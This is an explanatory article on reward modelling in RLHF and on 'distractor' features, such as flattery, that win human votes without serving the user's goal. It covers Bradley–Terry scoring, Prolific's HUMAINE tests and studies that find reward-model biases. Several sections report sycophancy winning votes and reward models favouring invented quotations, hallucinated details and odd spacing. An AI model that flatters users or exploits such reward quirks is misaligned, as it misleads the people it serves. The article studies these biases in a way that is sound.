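# Distractor features in reward modelling

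## How human comparisons become a reward signal

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write as a formula. A developer shows people pairs of AI answers and records which one they choose. The developer then trains one model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. A second model, the policy, is trained to write answers that score well, and this is the model the public uses. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts in 2020 and to follow general instructions in 2022, with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

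*The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, uses the word "distractor" for a feature of an answer that wins people's votes when they compare answers but is unrelated to how well the user's goal was met. Its main example is flattery. Finding a distractor requires some statistics, and understanding why it matters also requires some knowledge of how votes are used to train a model.

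### The preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person chose. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

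In practice, the format of human feedback varies. Some interfaces offer only a thumbs up or down, some a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that made labellers favour one answer. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone then discards the gradations and trains on "chosen" and "rejected". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

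The two items can also be whole conversations, as in HUMAINE, Prolific's study of how the public experiences AI. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the method in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. A participant picks a topic and chats with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages. After at least three turns (the median was six), the participant names an overall winner or a tie. Separate conversations would soon diverge, because a terse reply and a long tutorial invite different follow-up questions, and the vote would then compare two different tasks.

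Votes are noisy, too. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found the same rate among the researchers on an earlier summarisation project. Any model of such data has to predict probabilities, because the same pair can get different votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard choice dates from 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths combined: an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so practitioners write each strength as e raised to a score r that can take any value. The formula becomes

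P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the Rayleigh answer scores 1.5 and the vague one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the Rayleigh answer a 73.1% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. A reward score has meaning only relative to other scores, because the formula uses only the difference. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73.1%.

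To build the reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the training loss from the formula above. For each pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose. With the scores in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores harder towards the human choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still uses the same formula, training a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model with a single pass over human preference pairs.

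The Bradley–Terry model only approximates human preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit their votes. The model also gives each answer a single score for everybody, even when voters have different preferences.

### Features, log-odds and odds ratios

A researcher can also use the same equation to study what wins votes. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Under Bradley–Terry, the score difference equals the log-odds of winning.

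A researcher can now put measured features where the reward model's score stood. A feature is any measurable property of an answer or conversation: its word count, say, or a rating of how confident it sounds. For every pair the researcher subtracts B's value from A's to get A's advantage, and divides by the standard deviation of those advantages across the dataset, which is a measure of their typical size. The simplest regression is then

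log-odds that A wins = b × (A's advantage in standard deviations)

The fitted coefficient b is how much the log-odds rise when the advantage grows by one standard deviation. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and anything below 1 means the feature is associated with losing.

Prolific reports an odds ratio of 1.12 for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise regardless of merit, after adjusting for each model's overall strength. Two answers that are equal in every respect have 1 to 1 odds of winning. If one is a standard deviation more sycophantic but otherwise equal, its odds rise to 1.12 to 1, so it would win about 52.8% of the time (1.12 / 2.12). The table gives the same conversion for the range of odds ratios in Prolific's report.

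| Odds ratio per standard deviation | Win rate, one standard deviation ahead | Win rate, two standard deviations ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 47.6% | 45.3% |
| 0.96 | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.12 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 1.28 | 56.1% | 62.1% |
| 1.33 | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| 1.49 | 59.8% | 68.9% |

An odds ratio of 1.12 raises a 50% win rate to 52.8%, so it doesn't mean "12% more likely to win". The change is smaller when one answer is already the clear favourite. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying them by 1.12 raises the probability only to 91%. The ratio is also per standard deviation, which depends on the dataset, so an odds ratio from a collection where nearly all answers flatter a little isn't directly comparable with one from a collection where a few flatter a lot.

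### What it means to control for a variable

Suppose the politer answer wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons. In half of them, the politer answer is also more complete, and it wins 70% of the time. In the other half, the two answers are equally complete, and the politer one wins 50% of the time. Politeness seemed to help only because the politer answer was often also the more complete one. Controlling for completeness means comparing answers that are equally complete, and doing so here makes the apparent effect of politeness disappear.

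A regression does this without perfectly matched pairs. The researcher enters both features at once, and each gets its own coefficient. The coefficient on politeness then reflects how politeness relates to winning when completeness is held fixed.

Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length when comparing their trained policy's summaries with human-written references. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries, but those summaries were also longer, which might have explained the preference. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the votes, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths as inputs. They then set the length term to zero to predict the vote for two summaries of equal length. The policy's win rate against the references fell by about five percentage points, but their larger model still won around 65% of the time.

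Length accounted for some of the preference, but far from all of it. The five points are hard to interpret because a longer summary can cover more of the original post, which is part of a summary's purpose. Holding length fixed removes some of that legitimate advantage along with any reward for padding. Researchers can also control only for variables that somebody has measured. If nobody records accuracy and confident answers tend to be accurate, the coefficient on confidence will include part of the effect of accuracy.

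### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without people judging the answers. InstructGPT's final training stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the question about the sky, the policy would produce more explanations that resemble the Rayleigh answer.

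Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

Expected reward is the average score of the policy's own answers. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the policy's answers. The coefficient β sets how heavily this distance is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

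The objective has an exact solution, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses as a starting point. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e raised to the reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their final policies. At that value, a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour. If two answers began equally likely and one scores 0.115 higher, the ideal policy would write it ten times as often as the other.

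Best-of-n is a much simpler way to optimise. A developer samples n answers from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest, without training anything. Lambert calls it "the simplest possible reward-guided method". Selection still shifts the distribution of answers, but the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this bound to relate best-of-n to the penalised objective. The bound is 1.2 for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and only 5.2 for n = 512, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' final reinforcement-learning policies reached 14 and 18 on the same scale. Best-of-n therefore applies gentle optimisation pressure, and comparing the answers it keeps with those it discards is an easy way to see what a reward model favours.

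### The missing reason

In the blue sky example, the chosen answer gives the actual mechanism, but it is also longer (23 words against 19), more formal, and free of "and stuff". The annotator presumably chose it for the mechanism, but the label would be identical if they had chosen it for its formality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how an annotator weighs helpfulness, correctness, politeness and more, while the reward model receives one signal with no breakdown.

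Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. In their example, an annotator wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison happens to show a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model can fit all the votes by scoring redness. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then favour the small one.

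The robot's trainers need a few large blue boxes, because more votes of the same kind would not help. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that when two features always occur together, no analysis of the votes can separate their effects. If the features are only strongly correlated, separating their effects is possible but takes a great deal of data.

Better-chosen pairs would not fix every case, though. The annotator in the box example never cared about colour, but with language, the irrelevant feature may have influenced the vote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that scores confident answers higher is then predicting votes correctly, and the mistake is treating the vote as a measure of quality.

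A reward model can also favour longer summaries more than the people whose comparisons trained it. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

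## What makes a feature a distractor

Many features that win votes also help the user, and a developer would want a reward model to score those highly. To show that a feature wins votes without helping the user, a researcher needs a record of votes, a measurement of the feature, and a separate measurement of whether users achieved their goals. Prolific's HUMAINE study has all three.

### The HUMAINE study

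HUMAINE participants chat with two models side by side, then pick the better one, or call a tie, overall and on four dimensions: core task performance and reasoning; communication style and presentation; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; and trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues derived these dimensions from a pilot in which 514 people in the US tried six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals, and rated the models on 30 scales. Ratings on many of the scales were correlated, so the researchers merged those scales.

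Prolific looks for distractors in the overall vote, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a holistic judgement covering all aspects of the interaction. Only about 10% of these votes were ties, against 65% on trust, ethics and safety. Prolific found that the ratings aren't independent, with a single factor accounting for 65% of the variance across all five. Someone charmed by an answer may well rate its reasoning higher too, so the task-performance rating is a poor check on whether the task got done. Prolific instead uses a language model to score each conversation for goal achievement.

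The run to June 2026 covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 votes that named a winner. The feature analysis uses 49,383 of those votes.

Prolific has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers AI developers preference data and evaluations (*End-to-end evaluation and training data. Managed for you*), and they have more reason to pay for carefully recruited judges if raw votes are hard to interpret. The company also withholds the conversations to stop developers from tuning their models to them. Petrova and colleagues released the votes and some metadata from an earlier version of the study with 28 models, but outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether an answer with a high sycophancy score flattered anyone.

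### The three tests

Prolific calls a feature a distractor if it meets three conditions:

1. It wins within-model. The answer with more of the feature wins more often, after controlling for the overall strength of the two models.
2. Its correlation with goal achievement is near zero.
3. Its effect on winning survives controlling for goal achievement.

The control for model strength is needed because strong models may share habits unrelated to their strength. If the best models all use headings, votes they received for better reasoning will seem to be due to the headings. The other two conditions separate features that help the user from features that only please the voter.

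Suppose a study of cooking advice measures four features of each answer: how much it praises the cook, whether it covers every step, whether it adapts the recipe to what is in the cook's kitchen, and how many exclamation marks it has. All the numbers below are invented and control for model strength. They range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association.

| Feature | Association with winning | Correlation with goal achievement | Association with winning, goal achievement controlled | Distractor? |
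|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the cook | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Covers every step | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No |
| Adapts to the user's kitchen | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | No |
| Exclamation marks | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | No |

Exclamation marks are irrelevant to the cooking, but they don't win votes, so a reward model is unlikely to learn to reward them. Covering every step wins votes only because it helps people cook the dish, so it has no effect once goal achievement is held fixed. Praise meets all three conditions because it is irrelevant to the cooking, wins votes, and still wins them when goal achievement is held fixed.

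Responses that adapt the recipe win, and more than half of the effect remains after the control, as with praise. A researcher who relied on the control alone would have called adapting the recipe a distractor, but it doesn't count as one because it correlates with goal achievement.

### Correlation and control

The correlation test and the control test look like separate pieces of evidence, but they overlap almost completely. Let f be the feature, S goal achievement and y winning, all standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write r for the correlation between two of them. A linear regression with both predictors is

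y = b_f·f + b_S·S + error

Multiplying the equation by f and averaging gives r_fy = b_f + b_S·r_fS. Doing the same with S gives r_Sy = b_f·r_fS + b_S. Solving the two for b_f, the effect of the feature with goal achievement held fixed, gives a standard result that Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, also use:

b_f = (r_fy − r_fS·r_Sy) / (1 − r_fS²)

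The last numerical column of the table comes from this formula, with a correlation of 0.30 between goal achievement and winning.

If r_fS is zero, the formula reduces to b_f = r_fy, so controlling for goal achievement leaves the feature's effect unchanged, however strongly goal achievement correlates with winning. Prolific reports a correlation of 0.04 between sycophancy and goal achievement, and that controlling for goal achievement leaves the sycophancy effect unchanged. The second finding follows almost arithmetically from the first, so it isn't independent confirmation.

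Controlling for goal achievement is informative when a feature's correlation with it is small but not negligible. The result depends on how r_fy compares with the product r_fS·r_Sy. For example, a feature might have a correlation of 0.15 with goal achievement, which some researchers might treat as near zero, and a product of 0.045. Almost none of the feature's association with winning would remain after the control if that association were 0.05, but most of it would remain if it were 0.20. Prolific's definition sets no cut-off for "near zero", so the researcher has to decide what size is too small to matter. Statistical significance can't settle this, because with 49,383 votes the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.0045, and even a correlation of 0.02 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

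Read literally, the near-zero test excludes features that have a clear negative correlation with goal achievement, even if they help answers win. Suppose some answers promise that the recipe can't go wrong, and these answers tend to leave out the warnings a cook needs. If the promise has an association of 0.10 with winning and −0.30 with goal achievement, the formula gives a controlled effect of 0.21, about twice the original. Voters favour the promise although it makes the help worse, yet it doesn't count as a distractor. It would be more sensible to require that the feature have no appreciable *positive* correlation with goal achievement.

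The algebra is exact for linear models, but HUMAINE's odds ratios come from logistic regression, which introduces another effect. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) explains that logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29. Adding any variable that predicts the outcome therefore raises the total variance and scales up the other coefficients, even if the new variable is unrelated to the others. This means a feature's effect can grow slightly when goal achievement is added to the model. Prolific reports a within-model odds ratio of 1.28 for goal achievement, which is a coefficient of 0.25. Its square, about 0.06, is small compared with 3.29, so the other coefficients should grow by only about 1%.

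### Other definitions

The term "distractor features" predates Prolific's use of it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses it for inputs that have no bearing on the true reward but correlate with the preference labels, which in this study were used to train simulated robots. One robot is an arm that should reach for a target. Its true reward depends on the distance to the target and how much effort the arm spends, so how fast its joints turn is a distractor. The researchers knew this for certain because they had the formula for the reward.

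A distractor of this kind would generally fail Prolific's tests. Apart from label noise, joint speed can correlate with the robot's labels only by correlating with something that matters, because the labels come from the true reward. In the notation above, r_fy equals r_fS·r_Sy, and the controlled effect is zero. The same is true of the red toy box in the previous section. Flattery is different if Prolific is right that it sways the voters themselves, because a more varied sample would only make the estimate of its effect more precise.

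*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that act as judges. A researcher tells the judge to assess a primary criterion, and a distractor is an appealing feature that is irrelevant to that criterion. The judge is distracted if adding the feature changes its verdict while the answer's quality on the criterion stays the same. In one task, the criterion is whether an answer about paying taxes follows formatting instructions that a program can check: exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords, and bullet points in one paragraph. Rewriting the answer in a more assertive tone leaves its formatting unchanged, so a judge that now prefers it has made a mistake.

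It is harder to say that a HUMAINE participant has made a mistake. The overall vote invited participants to weigh everything, including tone and personality, and nobody told them to choose the model that best achieved their goal. Someone who preferred the more flattering model therefore followed the instructions. Prolific applies goal achievement as the criterion afterwards. That is reasonable for a developer, but calling a feature a "distractor" then means that it makes the votes less useful for judging goal achievement, not that the voters were wrong.

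Lamparth and colleagues don't use votes in their definition. They call a feature spurious if, given the prompt and all the other features on the researcher's list, the expected true reward doesn't depend on it. True reward means how good the answer really is. Their definition requires that answers can vary in one feature while the others stay fixed, which isn't always possible. For example, a very short answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks.

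Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which other features are on the list. Long answers tend to be more complete, so length carries information about completeness and counts as relevant if nobody measured completeness directly. If completeness is on the list, length may add nothing once completeness is held fixed, in which case it counts as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition will class many partly informative features as relevant, because it treats each feature as a whole and can't split length into useful detail and padding. They also define spuriousness relative to a particular distribution of prompts and answers, so a feature can be spurious in one dataset and relevant in another.

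Lamparth and colleagues' definition conditions on the prompt, so it can identify relevant features that Prolific's correlation test can miss. Suppose cautious language helps on half of questions, where the answer is uncertain, and has a correlation of 0.3 with goal achievement there. On the other half, where the answer is well known, it makes answers worse and the correlation is −0.3. If the two halves are otherwise alike, the overall correlation is zero, and caution looks unrelated to goal achievement although it matters on every question. Their definition would class caution as relevant, because the quality of the answer to a given prompt depends on it.

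Prolific's definition is still easier to use because researchers can estimate everything in it. By contrast, nobody can observe the true reward of an answer about grief or career choices, and Lamparth and colleagues concede that researchers can't fully identify spurious features from preference data alone. The drawback of Prolific's definition is that it uses a goal-achievement score as a proxy for quality.

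### Hard cases

A user writes that their mother died last week and asks how to close her bank account. Two answers give the same correct steps, but one opens with two sentences of condolence. If the goal is to close the account, the condolences don't help. They probably win that answer votes, which would make them a distractor by Prolific's tests, but few people would want a developer to train a model to leave them out.

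Part of the difficulty is how the researcher defines the feature. "Warmth" can cover both saying sorry for someone's loss and assuring them, with or without grounds, that they did everything right by their mother. If a scorer gives both statements the same mark for warmth, two quite different behaviours will share one coefficient. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the self-image they would like to have, which leaves room for ordinary kindness.

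Warmth and sycophancy can be defined separately, but training a model to be warm may still make it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found the effect described in its title, and also found that the warmer models were more sycophantic. The instructions for adding warmth called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and said to leave all factual details unchanged. Evidently, warmth that does no harm in a single answer can still be risky to train on.

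A user might ask which acid descaler will clean a toilet and get an answer that also warns, unprompted, that mixing it with bleach releases chlorine gas. In the scoring guide that Petrova and colleagues published, a conversation earns 4 out of 5 for goal achievement if it accomplishes the user's stated goal, and 5 if the model was proactive and gave "value beyond request". One judge could reasonably give a 5 for the warning, while another might see it as boilerplate and stay at 4. The correlation between warnings and goal achievement would depend on how the judge applies that criterion, and so would the verdict on whether warnings are a distractor. The main benefit of the warning is preventing an accident, and that benefit doesn't appear in the conversation.

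Users may also find warnings tiresome and vote against them. A warning is then closer to the reverse of a distractor, a useful feature that loses votes, and Prolific's three tests don't cover such features. A reward model trained on the votes would learn to avoid useful warnings as readily as it learned to flatter.

The value of humour depends heavily on the task. It is most of what a user wants from a limerick for a colleague's retirement party, but adds little to an answer about a tax deadline. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that humour, creativity and empathy may drive preferences in ways their dimensions don't capture, and report that 71.5% of conversations were information seeking. Suppose humour has a correlation of 0.5 with goal achievement in the 5% of conversations that call for it and none elsewhere. The correlation across the whole dataset would be about 0.025, low enough for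 humour to be mistaken for a distractor. Running the tests separately for each type of task would reveal the difference, provided there are enough votes of each type.

Hedging has been treated both as a distractor and as a quality worth rewarding. Prolific treats confidence without grounds as a distractor and regrets that appropriately hedged answers lose votes. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, lists hedging as a bias, describing it as a preference related to cautious language "independent of the underlying answer quality". The two positions are compatible if *BiasReducer* is referring to cautious wording, which can be measured by counting words like "perhaps", and Prolific to calibration, the match between how sure an answer sounds and how likely it is to be right. A reward model could err by favouring cautious wording and also by neglecting calibration.

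Prolific reports that the better-calibrated answer is slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91, so calibration fails the test of winning. Reversing the scale makes "poor calibration" the winning feature, with an odds ratio of 1 / 0.91, or about 1.10. But poor calibration includes needless doubt as well as false certainty, since an answer that hedges about the boiling point of water is also badly calibrated. The figure is evidence of a reward for overconfidence only if most of the badly calibrated answers were overconfident.

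Goal achievement is also hard to score in such cases. Suppose a user describes a mole and asks whether it is cancerous. The honest reply is that nobody can tell from a description and a doctor should look at it. A judge reading the conversation may decide that this leaves the user's core need unmet, which earns only 2 out of 5 in Petrova and colleagues' scoring guide. A reply that confidently calls the mole harmless may seem to meet the goal fully, and the relieved user may even thank the model. A score based on the conversation alone can therefore favour confident replies, as voters do.

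### What counts as the goal

These cases raise the same objection, that a feature can be valuable without serving the user's stated goal. People enjoy jokes and appreciate kindness, and it seems odd to treat those preferences as contamination because they didn't help with a bank account. On this view, Prolific simply assumes that only achieving the goal has value.

Prolific counts engagement, and attention to the user's particular situation, as part of what makes an answer good, because their effects on winning remain after controlling for goal achievement. But having an effect that remains after this control is also one of the conditions for being a distractor, so the same result counts in favour of engagement and against flattery. Only the correlation with goal achievement is left to distinguish them, and it can't do that for humour or condolences, which may be as unrelated to the task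 as flattery is. Flattery differs from a joke because it misleads people about themselves or their work, which is a moral difference that the regression doesn't measure.

Whether a feature is a distractor depends on the criterion used to judge the response. Condolences are a distractor if the goal is to close the account, but central if the goal is to comfort the user. Tripathi and colleagues build this into their definition by naming the criterion first, and Prolific's definition works the same way if we read "goal achievement" as one possible criterion. A claim that a feature is a distractor is therefore incomplete without the goal and who scored it.

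Users' own wishes don't always settle what the goal should be. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend and asks whether they were in the right may be hoping to hear yes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility. Affirmation helps if the goal is to feel better that evening, but it may work against the goal of keeping the friend, in which case it would be worse than a distractor.

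The goal cannot include everything the user enjoys. If it did, flattery would serve the goal by definition, and no feature that wins votes could be a distractor. To avoid this circularity, Prolific scores the conversations on measures other than the dimensions people voted on. A researcher should also fix the goal before looking at which features win, since it would otherwise be easy to widen the goal to excuse a feature they like. A study can have more than one goal. For the bereaved user, one score could measure whether the answer explained how to close the account, and another whether it offered appropriate comfort. Condolences would then count as a distractor only if they were unrelated to both goals.

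## Choosing and scoring the features to test

Researchers can only test whether a feature is a distractor once somebody has measured it, and a badly scored feature will give misleading results on every test. Researchers have found candidate features by listing them by hand, having language models label answers, learning features from the data, and having language models search for them.

### Lists drawn up by hand

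The simplest approach is to list a few features that voters might reward and measure each one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* used four: the answer's length, whether it contained signs of a refusal, how toxic it was, and how close its meaning was to the prompt's. A short list leaves few chances for a false positive, and a researcher who writes it before looking at the votes can't tailor it to them. Measuring length also requires no judgement, because a program counts words the same way every time.

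The drawback is that the list contains only features the researcher thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for explaining reward models' choices, adds that ready-made attributes may be too coarse. "Formatting", for example, covers bold type, lists and emojis, which a reward model may treat differently. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading reward model favoured bold text but not lists on a broad mix of prompts. It did favour lists when users asked for how-to guides.

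### Labels written by a language model

No simple program can tell whether an answer is empathetic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave that job to GPT-4. They had another model, Claude 2, brainstorm possible features, merged those that overlapped, and kept 24. Their data were 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more polite, more truthful, more concise and so on, or called the two similar. This gave every feature a value of +1, −1 or 0, and a logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

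log-odds that A wins = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₄φ₂₄

Each φ is GPT-4's verdict on one feature, and each α is that feature's weight. The researchers used a prior that favours weights close to zero, so a feature got a large weight only if there was solid evidence for it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis.

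The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and argued that any remaining errors mattered little in such a large dataset, but this is only partly right. Although more data averages out chance fluctuations in the votes, random labelling errors still tend to shrink a feature's coefficient, and consistent errors, such as mistaking long answers for rigorous ones, don't average out.

The wording of the questions also matters. The agreement question asked which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so confirming a correct belief counted the same as confirming a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their grader, also a language model, decides whether the user's claim is valid and rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched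 the majority label of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

They applied the grader to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and Community Alignment collected comparisons from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

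| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the preference for agreement was much stronger when users were right about a fact than when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. A simple agreement score would therefore count much deserved agreement as sycophancy. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was strong when users were right and even stronger when they were wrong about moral or personal matters. These comparisons don't control for model strength, but a researcher who scored only agreement would have missed the contrast.

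### Features learned from the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) derive the features from the data. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract B's embedding from A's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but in a form people can't interpret.

A sparse autoencoder makes the differences between A and B readable. It is a small network that compresses each difference into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it from them. On average, only about four of the 32 are non-zero per pair. This restriction makes each number more likely to represent one recognisable contrast, such as emojis against no emojis. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. This step doesn't use the votes.

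The researchers then show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. The model's description may be plausible but wrong, so they test its fidelity to the feature. A second language model reads the description and 300 other pairs, and chooses which answer in each pair fits the description better. If these choices don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature.

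Only now do they bring in the votes, with a separate regression for each remaining feature:

log-odds that A wins = a + b × (feature value) + c × (A's word count − B's word count)

The last term controls for length, so a feature gets no credit merely for being more common in long answers.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the answer with more Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) was predicted to win roughly 60% of the time, 19 percentage points more than the answer with less. Refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points. When the researchers read the pairs with the largest values, they found that answers correctly refusing toxic requests had lost to answers that often contained unsafe content.

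A feature's effect can also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer in Chatbot Arena and on Reddit but hurt it in hh-rlhf. A feature that wins votes in one dataset is therefore only a candidate for testing in another.

Movva and colleagues can't tell whether any of these features caused the votes, but they point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model trained on the votes could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

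On average, the 32 features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for hh-rlhf, where Sharma and colleagues' regression had nearly matched a reward model. The two studies used different parts of hh-rlhf and different measures of accuracy, but part of the gap is probably because Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 judge qualities such as truthfulness and relevance directly. These qualities are hard to recover from the difference between two embeddings.

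The main advantage of learned features is that they can include things nobody would have listed. Researchers can also use them to check, before paying for votes, which preferences a dataset can reveal. If the two answers in each pair are equally flattering, no number of votes will reveal a preference about flattery. The method is less suited to scoring sycophancy, because the embeddings cover only the answers, and whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said.

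Readable features also tend to predict less accurately. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared several ways of learning 32 features that predict the choices of language-model judges. The features from a sparse autoencoder predicted the choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 18 of the 32 had reliable descriptions. Methods that learned their features from the judges' choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features had reliable descriptions. Someone looking for distractors needs readable features, since a feature nobody can describe is hard to define, re-score or discuss.

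### Searches run by a language model

Wang and colleagues search a reward model instead of a set of votes, looking for features that it favours and a second judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours. A language model first reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the ranking. Another language model edits existing answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers keep the features that raise the reward most and that the judge favours least, ask for variations on them, and repeat the cycle.

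They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. One set of prompts asked for the assistant's opinions on politics. A sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. The reward model penalised spelling errors, and it penalised the next variation, repeated words, even more. But extra spaces between words, a feature researchers would be unlikely to list themselves, raised the reward by 0.91 on average. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time.

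The search also found a preference for invented quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested hallucinated details more generally. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 16% of the time. In all, 17 candidates reached the final test on new prompts, and 10 of them had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge.

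A quirk of the reward model isn't necessarily a distractor in Prolific's sense, because people may not share it. Few voters, for example, would probably choose an answer for its triple spaces. Wang and colleagues also note that a policy may never learn some of these habits, because it would rarely write such text.

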